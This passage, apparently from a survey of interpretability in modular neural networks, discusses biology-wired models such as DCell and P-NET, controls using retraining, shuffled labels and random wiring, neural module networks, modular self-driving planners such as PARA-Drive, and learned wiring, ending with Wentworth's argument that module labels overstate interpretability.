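$$h = T(x), \qquad y_j = H_j(h)$$

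Suppose the trunk outputs two numbers, and the heads for proteins $A$ and $B$ compute

$$y_A = 2h_1, \qquad y_B = h_1 + 3h_2$$

If a mutation lowers $h_1$ from 0.9 to 0.4, the prediction for $A$ falls by 1.0 and the prediction for $B$ by 0.5, and a reader can trace both drops to $h_1$. An engineer can also replace the head for $B$ without affecting predictions for $A$, because the heads are not connected to each other. If all the predictions go wrong at once, the fault is probably in the trunk.

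A reader still can't tell what $h_1$ stands for. The trunk could just as well output the sum $s = h_1 + h_2$ and the difference $d = h_1 - h_2$. Heads that compute $y_A = s + d$ and $y_B = 2s - d$ would then make exactly the same predictions, so both pairs of numbers fit the data equally well. If someone finds that $h_1$ responds to a certain pattern in the DNA, that response may be an accident of training.

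The heads' names are more reliable, since training fits each head to measurements of a single protein. But a head may compute very little. In this example, each head is a weighted sum, and the unnamed trunk does all the difficult computation.

### Networks wired after a catalogue of the cell

In a visible neural network, the interior neurons also have names. *Designing interpretable deep learning applications for functional genomics* (van Hilten, Katz and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which each neuron represents a biological entity, such as a gene or a pathway (a group of genes that work together), and only biologically meaningful connections remain. Biologists adopted the design partly to make networks readable and partly because genetic data have too many inputs for fully connected layers.

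The hierarchy usually comes from an ontology, a catalogue that arranges terms from specific to general. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* explains how the ontology determines the connections between layers. The weight from term $i$ to term $j$ in the next layer is adjustable if $i$ is a child of $j$ in the ontology, and otherwise stays at zero. The review lists ten methods that use some version of this rule, the earliest being DCell, a model of baker's yeast.

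*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma et al., 2018) presents DCell, a model designed to predict a yeast cell's growth from its genetic make-up. DCell has 2,526 cellular subsystems and was trained on several million genotypes, according to Ideker's *Developing the D-Cell*. The growth measurements came from a robotic system that combines mutations in new strains, according to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*. Genes form the bottom layer, and a single neuron at the top represents growth.

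Each subsystem in between has its own group of neurons. *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of reading notes that quotes the DCell paper, gives the group sizes as 20 to 1,075 neurons and explains that one neuron can't capture a component that does several jobs. Every neuron in a child's group connects to every neuron in its parent's group. Groups of this size can represent complicated states, but they also make the interfaces between modules large. A subsystem called "DNA repair" passes at least 20 unlabelled numbers to its parent, and the wiring doesn't show which of them, if any, describe repair.

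DCell has its own measure of a subsystem's importance, called Relative Local Improvement in Predictive Power (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*). The name suggests that it compares a subsystem with its immediate inputs, rather than measuring the subsystem's share of the final output. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. Some subsystems behaved like logic gates. A subsystem acting as an OR gate, for example, would keep working as long as either of its two parts worked.

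Ideker reports that DCell simulates growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. Laboratory observations are a demanding standard, but the comparison doesn't show how much of DCell's accuracy came from its hierarchy.

### P-NET: genes, pathways and missing links

According to the news release *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018), Ideker also hoped for a version that would use a patient's mutations to predict how aggressive the cancer is. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, a network built for a similar purpose. It distinguishes primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that have become resistant to treatment. The data covered 680 primary tumours and 333 resistant metastatic ones.

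P-NET has three inputs for each gene: whether it has a mutation, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. These three feed one gene module. Above the genes are five layers of pathways, from narrow ones to broad biological processes, with links copied from a curated database called Reactome. Each layer computes

$$y = f\big((M * W)^T x + b\big)$$

where $x$ is the output of the layer below, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a list of constants and $f$ squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. $M$, the mask, is a table with a 1 for every link in Reactome and a 0 everywhere else, and the star multiplies the two tables entry by entry. If genes 1 and 2 belong to pathway $A$, and genes 2 and 3 to pathway $B$, then

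$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A = f(w_{1A}x_1 + w_{2A}x_2 + b_A), \qquad B = f(w_{2B}x_2 + w_{3B}x_3 + b_B)$$

The zero between gene 1 and pathway $B$ cancels both the weight there and the signal that would adjust it. This is hard modularity, meaning that training can't create the link. The mask leaves P-NET with slightly over 71,000 weights, while fully connecting the same nodes would require more than 270 million.

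A gene module's name is about as reliable as the longitude module's in the house-price model, because the module receives data on that gene and nothing else. The mask guarantees only which genes can affect a pathway module, and what the module computes from them depends on training.

### How P-NET trains its intermediate modules

Elmarakeby and colleagues attached a small predictor to each of the six hidden layers so that each layer would be useful by itself. Each predictor estimates from its own layer whether the cancer is metastatic. Training gives more weight to errors from the later layers, which have fewer nodes and are therefore harder to predict from. The final prediction is the average of the six estimates.

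This procedure trains the module called "cell cycle checkpoints" to help predict metastasis. A concept bottleneck model learns from labels for each concept, but the data here contain no measurement of how active the checkpoints are in each tumour. If some other combination of the same genes predicts metastasis better than checkpoint activity does, training will favour that combination.

The averaging also adds routes that a diagram of the pathways doesn't show. The gene layer's predictor feeds into the final average without passing through any pathway module, so it could push the prediction towards "metastatic" even if a doctor found nothing unusual in those modules.

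### Assigning importance to a module

P-NET ranks its modules using DeepLIFT, a method that compares the output for a patient with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the modules of a layer. If the output is 0.9 and the reference output is 0.2, three modules might get 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to the difference of 0.7. To get one score per module, Elmarakeby and colleagues sum its shares $C_i^s$ over the test patients $s$ and drop the sign:

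$$C_i = \left|\sum_s C_i^s\right|$$

Positive and negative contributions cancel in this sum. A module that adds 0.3 for half the patients and subtracts 0.3 for the other half scores zero, although it affects every prediction.

The team also tried to correct for genes and pathways with very many links. They divide a module's score by its number of links if that number is more than five standard deviations above the average. The correction starts abruptly, so if the threshold were 50 links, a score of 10 would stay the same for a module with 50 links but drop to about 0.2 for a module with 51.

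Known prostate cancer genes such as *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53* ranked highly, as did the less expected *MDM4*. When the team disabled *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the cells' viability fell by about 50 to 80%. A drug that blocks the MDM4 protein worked better on cells with an intact *TP53* gene, which fits what biologists know about how the two interact. These results are good evidence that P-NET can identify a gene worth studying, but weaker evidence for the hierarchy, because *MDM4* is itself a named input and a simple count also showed that extra copies of it were much more common in resistant tumours.

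### Accuracy against dense networks

P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that in 93% of pairs with one metastatic and one primary tumour, it gave the metastatic one the higher score. It outperformed standard methods such as logistic regression and decision trees. On patients from two other studies, it classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones correctly.

Elmarakeby and colleagues also trained a dense network, in which every node in one layer connects to every node in the next, with the same number of weights as P-NET. They varied the number of training samples from 100 to 811. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every size, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500 samples. A dense network with as many nodes as P-NET and 14 million weights also performed worse than P-NET.

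P-NET's advantage could come from its connections being biologically correct or just from its having fewer connections than a dense network. A network with few connections is less prone to memorizing a small dataset, whatever the connections represent, so comparisons with dense networks can't separate the two explanations.

### Why an ontology is not a tree

Many genes belong to more than one pathway, so a network that links genes to pathways is not a tree. In a tree that merges towards the output, each module feeds exactly one other. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* describes a network for colorectal cancer with 9,749 genes, 1,792 pathways and 76,925 links between them. The median gene belongs to four pathways, but the average is almost eight because a minority of genes belong to a great many.

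If a gene feeds four pathways, and each pathway feeds two broader processes that feed the output, the gene can affect the output through eight routes. Its total effect is still easy to measure by changing its input, but each pathway's share is less certain. If two pathways contain the same informative gene, training can send the gene's effect through either pathway or split it between them, much as two additive modules with identical inputs can share one effect in any proportion.

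A module can also look important because it has many connections. Suppose every gene is equally informative, every weight is 0.02, and every gene's value goes from 0 to 1 when the cancer is metastatic. The weighted inputs add up to 0.8 for a pathway with 40 genes and 0.08 for one with four. After the squeezing function, the outputs are about 0.66 and 0.08. The large pathway's output therefore changes about eight times as much, although its genes are no more informative than the small pathway's.

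Fortelny and Bock met both problems in a related design, described in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. Ordinary training gave high accuracy, but the importance scores of hidden modules were hard to reproduce where the biological network had redundant routes, and uneven connectivity shifted the scores regardless of the data. They changed the training method to reduce these effects and tested the changes on simulated data for which the right answer was known.

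### Training P-NET again fifty times

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) asked whether P-NET had the same problems. Training starts from random weights, and P-NET's published code fixed the random numbers so that everyone would get the same network. The researchers kept the same data and wiring but trained 50 more copies from different starting weights.

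The copies predicted about as well as the original, so their importance scores were equally plausible. The scores agreed for many modules but differed for a significant number. In each of the two layers nearest the output, the module that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the copies. A biologist who followed up the top-ranked module from the published network would have been relying partly on an arbitrary choice of random numbers.

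DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two copies ranged from 0.98 (almost perfect agreement) to −0.98 (almost perfect reversal).

Of the 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one other had a control for the effects of wiring. Chen and colleagues also warn against relying on a single training run. They criticize papers that show only selected examples in which a model agrees with known biology, since the model might disagree with it in the cases not shown.

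### Measuring the effect of the wiring

Repeated training reveals random variation but not a bias that every copy shares. To look for such a bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data.

In one experiment they made every gene a perfect predictor. All the metastatic samples had a mutation in every gene and extra copies of every gene, and the primary samples had neither. No gene was more informative than another, so any consistent difference in importance had to come from the wiring. The modules' scores still differed, in much the same way in every copy of the network. The top modules scored far higher on the real data than in this control, which suggests that their importance didn't come only from their position. Many modules lower down scored at least as high in the control as on the real data.

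In the other experiment, the researchers kept the real genetic data but shuffled the labels, so there was nothing to learn. The networks did no better than chance on new patients, yet some modules still scored consistently high, with scores similar in size to those from the real labels. The shuffled-label scores correlated at 0.48 with the real-label scores, compared with 0.25 for scores from the artificial perfect predictors.

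Esser-Skala and Fortelny then compared the importance scores with two measures of a module's position in the network. Reachability counts the nodes that have a route to the module, and betweenness counts the shortest paths that run through it. Both were highly correlated with importance, for real and shuffled labels alike. The number of direct links was less closely related to importance, which explains why P-NET's correction for that number had not solved the problem. A module with few direct links can still receive information from thousands of genes if those links lead to large pathways.

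Their proposed correction has three steps:

1. Train many copies on the real data and many on shuffled labels.
2. Put the importance scores from both sets on a common scale.
3. Subtract each module's score on shuffled labels from its score on real labels, and average the result over the copies.

They tested this by training P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer to predict metastasis. Before correction, the scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, so a biologist would have found much the same "important" modules whichever cancer the data came from. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

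The corrected scores are evidently more specific to each disease, but they could still be wrong. In the original prostate data, *AR* and *MDM4* remained important after correction, while *TP53* got a negative score. Esser-Skala and Fortelny count this as a success, because *TP53* takes part in so many processes that it is known to distort this kind of analysis. Elmarakeby and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that links *TP53* to metastatic prostate cancer. A gene can be both well connected and relevant to the disease, so a simple subtraction may remove a real effect along with the bias. Repeated training and shuffled labels still seem like the minimum for publishing a ranking of modules.

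### Random hierarchies with equally few connections

Researchers can test whether the biology in the wiring improves predictions by replacing the true links with the same number of random ones. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, did this for 15 published models, some of which use pathways to wire the network and others to arrange the input data. In the wired networks, each neuron kept its number of connections, so a pathway with 40 genes became a module with 40 random genes. The team trained each version on 20 random splits of the data.

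Random links did as well as biological ones in 12 of the 15 models and significantly better in the other three. The table shows some of the results. The measures differ by row, but 1 is always a perfect score. P-NET and BINN have several random versions.

| Model | Task | Biological links | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Type of prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
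| BINN | Patient groups from protein data | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 (significantly better) |
| PathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | 0.801 | 0.806 (significantly better) |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | 0.632 | 0.645 (significantly better) |

Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 different random wirings for five of the models to check that their first had not been a lucky pick, and found nothing unusual about it. They also removed the most predictive inputs in stages, in case a few strong genes were hiding the benefit of pathways, but the pathway-based and randomly wired versions performed similarly at every stage.

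The three wins for random links are narrow, at 0.005, 0.005 and 0.013. The 20 splits also reuse the same patients, which tends to make differences look more significant than they are. The ties don't rule out a modest benefit from the biology, because P-NET's score varied by about 0.02 from split to split.

Even so, the results change how one should read earlier comparisons with dense networks. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review, notes that PINNet had outperformed networks without biological information. Caranzano and colleagues got the same score from PINNet with random links, so its advantage probably came from having few connections. BINN and DeepKEGG worked significantly better with a different number of connections from the one based on biology.

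Caranzano and colleagues suggest that pathway databases may be too incomplete or too static to help with prediction. Another possible reason is that one of P-NET's six predictors takes its input directly from the gene layer, so shuffling the pathways above that layer can't remove the information this predictor uses.

Biological links did help in at least one case. *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* describes a network that predicts cognitive test scores from several kinds of molecular data. Shuffling its biological links while keeping their number the same raised the squared error for most of the tests, most clearly for ADAS11 and MMSE. But some of the altered networks had a slightly lower average absolute error than the original on three of the four tests.

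The two measures can disagree because squaring gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2.0, and their squares average 7.0. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2.4 average 2.1, but their squares average 4.4. The biological links in HINN may therefore have prevented a few large mistakes without improving the typical prediction.

### What a tie means for the names

When a network with random links predicts as well as one with biological links, accuracy is not evidence that the modules represent the processes they are named after. For example, there is no reason to call a module of 40 random genes "cell cycle checkpoints". If a network of such modules predicts equally well, good predictions don't show that the module with biological links represents checkpoints.

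A tie doesn't show that the names are wrong, either. The properly wired module still receives information only from genes in its pathway, and it might represent the pathway's activity well even if the task doesn't require it to. Accuracy doesn't measure specialization, the degree to which a module does one job that the others don't.

Caranzano and colleagues go further and conclude that biological links brought no clear advantage in interpretability. Their evidence is about how the networks rank input features. Of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 had known links to tumours when the network used biological wiring, and 20 did when the wiring was random. In BINN, the feature rankings from the biological and random versions had a correlation of 0.56. So a researcher who only wants a list of genes may not need the pathways. But these results provide little evidence about the pathway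 modules, because the random network has no corresponding modules to compare them with.

Two networks with the same AUC may also make errors on different patients. *Reusability report* (2023), an earlier study, compared P-NET with randomly wired versions and other designs. It found that networks with different architectures made wrong predictions for particular patients, and that these errors persisted when the same architecture started from new random weights. A doctor choosing between two such networks would need to know which patients each is likely to get wrong.

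## Experiments that change only the arrangement

Caranzano and colleagues found that random links mostly worked as well as biological ones, but nobody knows the right arrangement for predicting metastasis, so the biological links may have been the wrong ones for the task. In an artificial task, researchers know how the answer is computed because they designed the task. They can keep the modules and data the same, change only the connections, and test whether the arrangement that matches the computation does better. These experiments mostly measure accuracy and how well it carries over to new cases, not whether people find one arrangement easier to understand.

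### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers questions about pictures by assembling a different network for each question. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) describes its three components. A program generator turns the question into a layout of sub-tasks, a library holds a module for each sub-task, and an execution engine connects the modules and runs them. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", the layout is a small tree in which one module looks for the green object, another looks for the 2, and a third compares their positions.

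In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues credit the design to Andreas and colleagues, who in 2016 built modules by hand for tasks such as finding and comparing, and derived each layout from the question's grammar. Later versions trained a network to predict the layout, but needed several thousand correct layouts as examples. The layout gives a reader a short list of named steps for every answer, but only separate tests can show whether each module carries out its step.

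### One task, three ways to connect three modules

Bahdanau and colleagues designed a task called SQOOP to test whether such networks can handle new combinations of familiar things. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. The 36 objects and 4 relations give $36 \times 35 \times 4 = 5{,}040$ questions.

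Both objects in the question always appear in the image. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, A is still to the left of some other object, and some other object is to the left of B. A network therefore can't answer reliably by just finding A and checking that something is to its right.

In the hardest version, each object on the left side of a question has only one partner on the right side during training. That leaves 144 training questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners, and a control version includes all 35. Every version has a million training examples, but the harder ones use fewer distinct questions.

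The networks have one module for each word in the question. If $v$ stands for the image features and $f_X$, $f_Y$ and $f_R$ for the modules of the first object, the second object and the relation, the tree computes

$$s_1 = f_X(v), \qquad s_2 = f_Y(v), \qquad s_3 = f_R(s_1, s_2)$$

and the chain computes

$$s_1 = f_X(v), \qquad s_2 = f_Y(s_1), \qquad s_3 = f_R(s_2)$$

A final classifier turns $s_3$ into yes or no. The third design, the chain with shortcuts, has the same arrows between modules as the chain, but $f_Y$ and $f_R$ also receive the image features directly.

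The tree was nearly perfect even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing in that version and still failed badly with 18 partners, though it learned the task easily when training included every pair. With the shortcuts added, the chain did about as well as general-purpose networks for answering questions about pictures. The best of these networks, MAC, had an average error of 14% in the hardest version, and FiLM had 35%.

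### Why the tree fits

Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree so that $f_X$ and $f_Y$ could each learn to locate an object and $f_R$ could learn to compare two locations, whatever the objects were. The input to $f_X$ does not depend on the second object, so if $f_X$ has learned to find A, it finds A in the same way when the question pairs A with an unfamiliar object.

In the chain, $f_A$ must pass on A's position along with everything later modules will need from the image. If A is paired only with B in training, $f_A$ never has to preserve D's position. On a question about whether A is left of D, that position may therefore be lost before $f_D$ runs. This would explain why the shortcuts help and why the chain works once training includes every pair. It is also consistent with the low agreement among five chains trained on the hardest version, which scored only 0.05 on new questions, where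 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

But the tree only makes the right solution possible. If A always comes with B, $f_A$ could locate both while $f_B$ does nothing, and the network would still answer every training question correctly. When D'Amario and colleagues reduced the training images to the two objects in the question and paired each object with only one other, the tree's accuracy on new pairs fell from over 99% to 84% with one type of module and 88.5% with another. In such images, a module can find A by selecting whatever isn't B, which no longer works when the other object is D.

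Some general-purpose networks learned a similar division of labour by themselves. Three of 15 MAC networks had error rates of about 0.5% in the hardest version, and in these, one internal unit focused on the first object's name and another on the second's. The other 12 had the same design and training questions, so whether a network learned this division depended on chance.

### Letting training choose the layout

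If the tree is so much better, one might expect training to discover it. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with a network that combines both layouts and adjusts the probability of each:

$$p(\text{yes}) = p(\text{tree})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{tree}) + p(\text{chain})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{chain})$$

The experiments used two kinds of module. Residual modules have separate weights for each word, while Find modules share one set of weights and use the word only to strengthen or weaken certain signals. The table gives averages over five runs in the hardest version.

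| Module type | Probability of the tree at the start | Probability of the tree after training | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% |

Networks that began with a low probability of the tree stayed with the chain, probably because the chain can also fit the training questions, so the training errors do little to push the networks toward the tree. More variety helped somewhat. With 18 partners per object, three of the five Residual networks that started at 0.1 moved to a high probability of the tree, but none of the Find networks did. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 0.1 is a generous start, because a harder task would have an enormous number of possible layouts.

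The second row shows a network that answers well without having settled on a layout. When the researchers tested its two halves separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. If the tree gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the chain gives it 0.3, the combined probability is $0.56 \times 0.99 + 0.44 \times 0.3 \approx 0.69$, so the answer is still yes, but with less confidence. A reader couldn't tell from the 1.64% error alone that almost half the weight was on an arrangement whose accuracy is close to chance.

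In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree and let training decide which words each module would respond to. The average error was 27% with one partner per object and 3% with two. In the hardest version, networks generalized only when one lower module responded mainly to the first object's name and the other to the second's. With two partners, many networks generalized well although their modules responded to a mix of both names. The right arrangement and good accuracy on new questions therefore don't guarantee that each module specializes.

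### How finely to divide the work

D'Amario and colleagues kept the correct layout and varied how many sub-tasks share a module. For example, a network that answers questions about colours could have one module for everything, one for all colours, or one each for red, green and blue. They applied these options at three stages: the encoder that first processes the image, the modules in the layout, and the final classifier.

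The main test used handwritten digits that vary in category, colour, brightness and size, with 450 possible combinations. The networks were trained on some combinations and tested on others. The best networks had a separate image encoder for each group of related sub-tasks, such as those about colour or size. Using one module for everything gave the worst results, and using one for each value was also clearly worse than using one for each group. Some gaps were about 15 percentage points. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations made no difference in the tasks where the team tried it.

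A further experiment gave Vector-NMN, an existing neural module network, separate encoders for concepts such as colour, material and shape, and tested it on a harder dataset of three-dimensional shapes. In training, cubes and cylinders each came in only some colours, and the test swapped the colours. The separate encoders raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it from 98.0% to 94.4% on familiar combinations. The effect also varied by type of question. Accuracy at naming an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%, while accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same shape fell from 89% to 79%.

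The best groups correspond to ordinary concepts, which helps a reader of the network because a single "colour" encoder is easier to keep in mind than separate modules for five colours. But the main comparison doesn't include random groups of the same size, so the benefit could come partly from having a moderate number of modules. D'Amario and colleagues also chose the groups by hand and supplied the correct layouts, which a designer may not have for a new problem.

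### Driving systems in sequence and in parallel

The same choice arises in self-driving cars. The traditional design is a chain in which perception finds the road and other vehicles, prediction estimates where the vehicles will go, and planning chooses a path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the usual argument for this design, that faults are easier to locate, and the usual objection, that one mistake, such as misreading a traffic light, can spread through the later stages.

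Newer systems keep the modules but train them together. One of them, UniAD, builds a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings as seen from above. Its modules read this grid and also pass information to one another:

- The mapping module identifies lanes and road edges.
- The motion module tracks other road users and predicts their paths.
- The occupancy module predicts which areas will be occupied.
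- The planning module chooses the car's own path.

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) removed connections from UniAD to see which ones the planner needed. Using recorded drives, they measured how often the planned path would have hit something and how far it was from the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

| Connections | Collisions | Distance from the human's path |
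|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.40% | 0.83 m |
| Without mapping → motion | 0.30% | 0.75 m |
| Without occupancy → planning | 0.16% | 0.74 m |
| Without either of these | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Without these or motion → occupancy | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Without these or motion → planning | 0.20% | 0.57 m |

Weng and colleagues then removed all four connections to produce PARA-Drive, a flat arrangement in which each module reads the grid but not the other modules' outputs. It had a collision rate of 0.17% and an average distance of 0.56 m. Its mapping and prediction were about as accurate as UniAD's, and planning ran almost three times as fast because the other modules could be switched off.

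These results show that the planner can do without the connections, but not that sequences are worse in general. The biggest gains came from removing two connections with specific faults. The mapping module passed on noisy early results, and the occupancy module fed a correction step that was absent from training and often produced zigzag paths. When Weng and colleagues restored the mapping connection with cleaner information, the system was only slightly worse than without it. Removing the last two connections seems to have reduced accuracy slightly, although differences this small may be noise.

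They also tested what the planner should receive if it has no access to the grid. The planner had a collision rate of 0.97% when it received the boxes that the motion module draws around other road users, and 0.14% when it received that module's internal features, which a person can't read. For the mapping module, the rates were 1.22% with the finished map and 0.20% with the internal features. Like a strict concept bottleneck, an interface that people can inspect leaves out information that the next module could use.

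### What the display explains

Suppose a car is running PARA-Drive, and it brakes while its screen shows a pedestrian ahead. The planner doesn't read the motion module's output, so it would choose the same path if an engineer deleted the pedestrian from that output or switched the module off. A passenger will naturally take the pedestrian to be the reason for braking, but the display shows only that the grid contains enough information to find a pedestrian, not that the planner used this information.

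The modules do matter during training, because they shape the grid that the planner uses. When Weng and colleagues trained the system without the occupancy module, the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, and planned paths left the road 4.19% of the time, up from 0.32%. This comparison explains why the planner performs well in general, but not why the car braked on a particular occasion.

Weng and colleagues say that PARA-Drive doesn't compromise interpretability, since the modules can run whenever someone needs a display or a safety check. The safety check is useful because a separate program can stop the car if the motion module predicts that a pedestrian will step into the planned path, whatever input the planner used. The display also helps to locate faults. A pedestrian missing from the screen suggests a problem in the grid, while a planned path that runs through a visible pedestrian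 suggests a problem in the planner. Both conclusions are less certain than in a chain, because the motion module and the planner can make separate mistakes with the same grid.

Even when the modules are in sequence, correcting a module's output doesn't change the plan if the planner uses internal features instead. In UniAD, the boxes on the screen and the planner's input both come from the motion module's features, so correcting a box by hand wouldn't change the plan. OccNet gives its planner the finished outputs of the perception modules, so a correction can affect the car's path, just as a radiologist's correction to a concept affected the arthritis model's output.

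### Tests in which the car's choices matter

PARA-Drive's results come from open-loop tests, in which the system plans a path but the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, so a small mistake can put the car in a position the human driver was never in. A system that barely perceives anything can still score well in open-loop tests. AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's own speed and movements, came within 0.56 m of the human's path on average, the same as PARA-Drive. But in the 686 moments that involved turns or other manoeuvres, its collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

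The scoring method also affects how systems compare. The published average errors of UniAD and another system, VAD, were 1.03 m and 0.72 m. When Weng and colleagues scored both the same way, the errors were 0.95 m and 0.91 m. Under an older method, even the human drivers' real paths had a "collision" rate of 0.38%, mostly because it checked for collisions on a coarse grid of half-metre squares.

*DriveTransformer* (Jia et al., 2025) criticizes PARA-Drive for relying on open-loop tests. In its own design, tasks also run in parallel, but each can read every other task's features at every layer. The paper reports the best results at the time on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark run in a simulator. "Parallel" can therefore mean either that no task reads another or that every task can read all the others. In the first kind of design, mapping doesn't influence planning, so there is no influence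 to trace.

*HiP-AD* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. On 55 simulated routes, a version that ran perception and planning side by side over repeated rounds did significantly better than one that finished perception before it started planning. This supports parallel designs in closed-loop driving, although it didn't test PARA-Drive's separate modules.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that PARA-Drive lacks closed-loop results. Their version of UniAD connects the mapping, tracking and occupancy modules directly to the planner, so information doesn't have to pass through several stages. They report that their method makes driving systems over six times as fast with about the same accuracy. But the method also lowers numerical precision and optimizes the hardware, so the speedup is only weak evidence about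 the effect of the wiring.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, a 2024 paper, goes further and drops the perception and prediction modules. Its system takes 138 milliseconds per plan, while UniAD takes 465 and spends 72% of that time on those modules. A designer who keeps them only for the display would have to justify the extra time with evidence that the display helps someone.

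### Learning the wiring from data

Bahdanau and colleagues gave their network two layouts to choose from. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, let training choose among a vast number of wirings. Their method, Learned Wiring or LeWi, gives each neuron a position in a three-dimensional space. Two neurons in neighbouring layers have a connection only if the distance $d$ between them is less than a fixed radius $R$. The effective weight is

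$$\tilde w = \begin{cases} w\,\sigma(R^2 - d^2) & \text{if } d < R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is an ordinary adjustable weight and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the standard setting of $R^2 = 1.5$, neurons at a distance of 1 have a connection at 62% of its full weight, and neurons at a distance of 1.3 have none. Training moves two connected neurons closer together if a stronger connection would reduce the errors, and further apart if a weaker one would.

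Zhou and colleagues tested the method on data generated from known computation graphs, such as a tree that combines eight inputs in pairs. The networks saw only the inputs and the final outputs. Each network was scored by the area under its learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples. LeWi's area was 20% smaller than a dense network's for a tree, 34% smaller for a graph that reuses intermediate results, and 56% smaller for separate modules whose outputs are added up. Dense networks did better when the target was a single function that combined all the inputs at once, so a wiring method that favours small parts can make learning worse when the task doesn't divide into such parts.

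A network wired after the true graph did even better. For the tree, LeWi closed about half the gap between the dense network and the one wired after the true graph. On the targets made of small parts, learned connections did better than fixed random ones, perhaps because these artificial tasks have a suitable wiring to find. This was not the case in the biological networks.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the wiring itself. They grouped neurons that lay close together, drew an arrow between two groups if more than half the possible connections were active, and compared the result with the true graph. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the network's arrows that are right, with recall, the share of the true arrows that the network has:

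$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the true graph has ten arrows and the network has eight, of which six are right, the precision is 0.75, the recall is 0.6 and the score is 0.67. Across four kinds of target, LeWi's scores were on average more than three times those of untrained or randomized networks. The average score was 0.47 for arrows that start at an intermediate result, which are harder to get right than those from the inputs. Missing arrows were more common than false ones.

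A network with a low score can still compute the right function, because several graphs can represent the same function. Even a high-scoring network doesn't come with names for its groups of neurons. The researchers matched groups to steps in the true computation by using the correct value of every intermediate step, which they had because they generated the data themselves. A biologist who trained LeWi on tumour data would get groups and arrows, but would still have to work out what each group represents.

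## Whether a module does what its name says

LeWi's groups of neurons have no names, but in most of the networks described so far the designers chose the names before training. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that such names make a model look easier to understand than it is. His example is a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The equations don't depend on these labels. They could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings would make the model unreadable without changing its predictions.

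Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting what is inside a model to things in the world, and a label assumes that connection. A fair test would be to delete the labels and work out again what each node represents. He thinks researchers are no better at this for a node labelled "tree" in a causal model than for an unlabelled neuron in a network, where the missing label at least reflects how little they know.

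One reader agreed with the argument but found the title too strong. This reader said that a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but that neither is easier if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. Another reader replied that flexible probabilistic models usually need about as many parameters as neural networks. They need far fewer only when someone already understands the process well enough to constrain the model, or when the data are too noisy to support a complex one.

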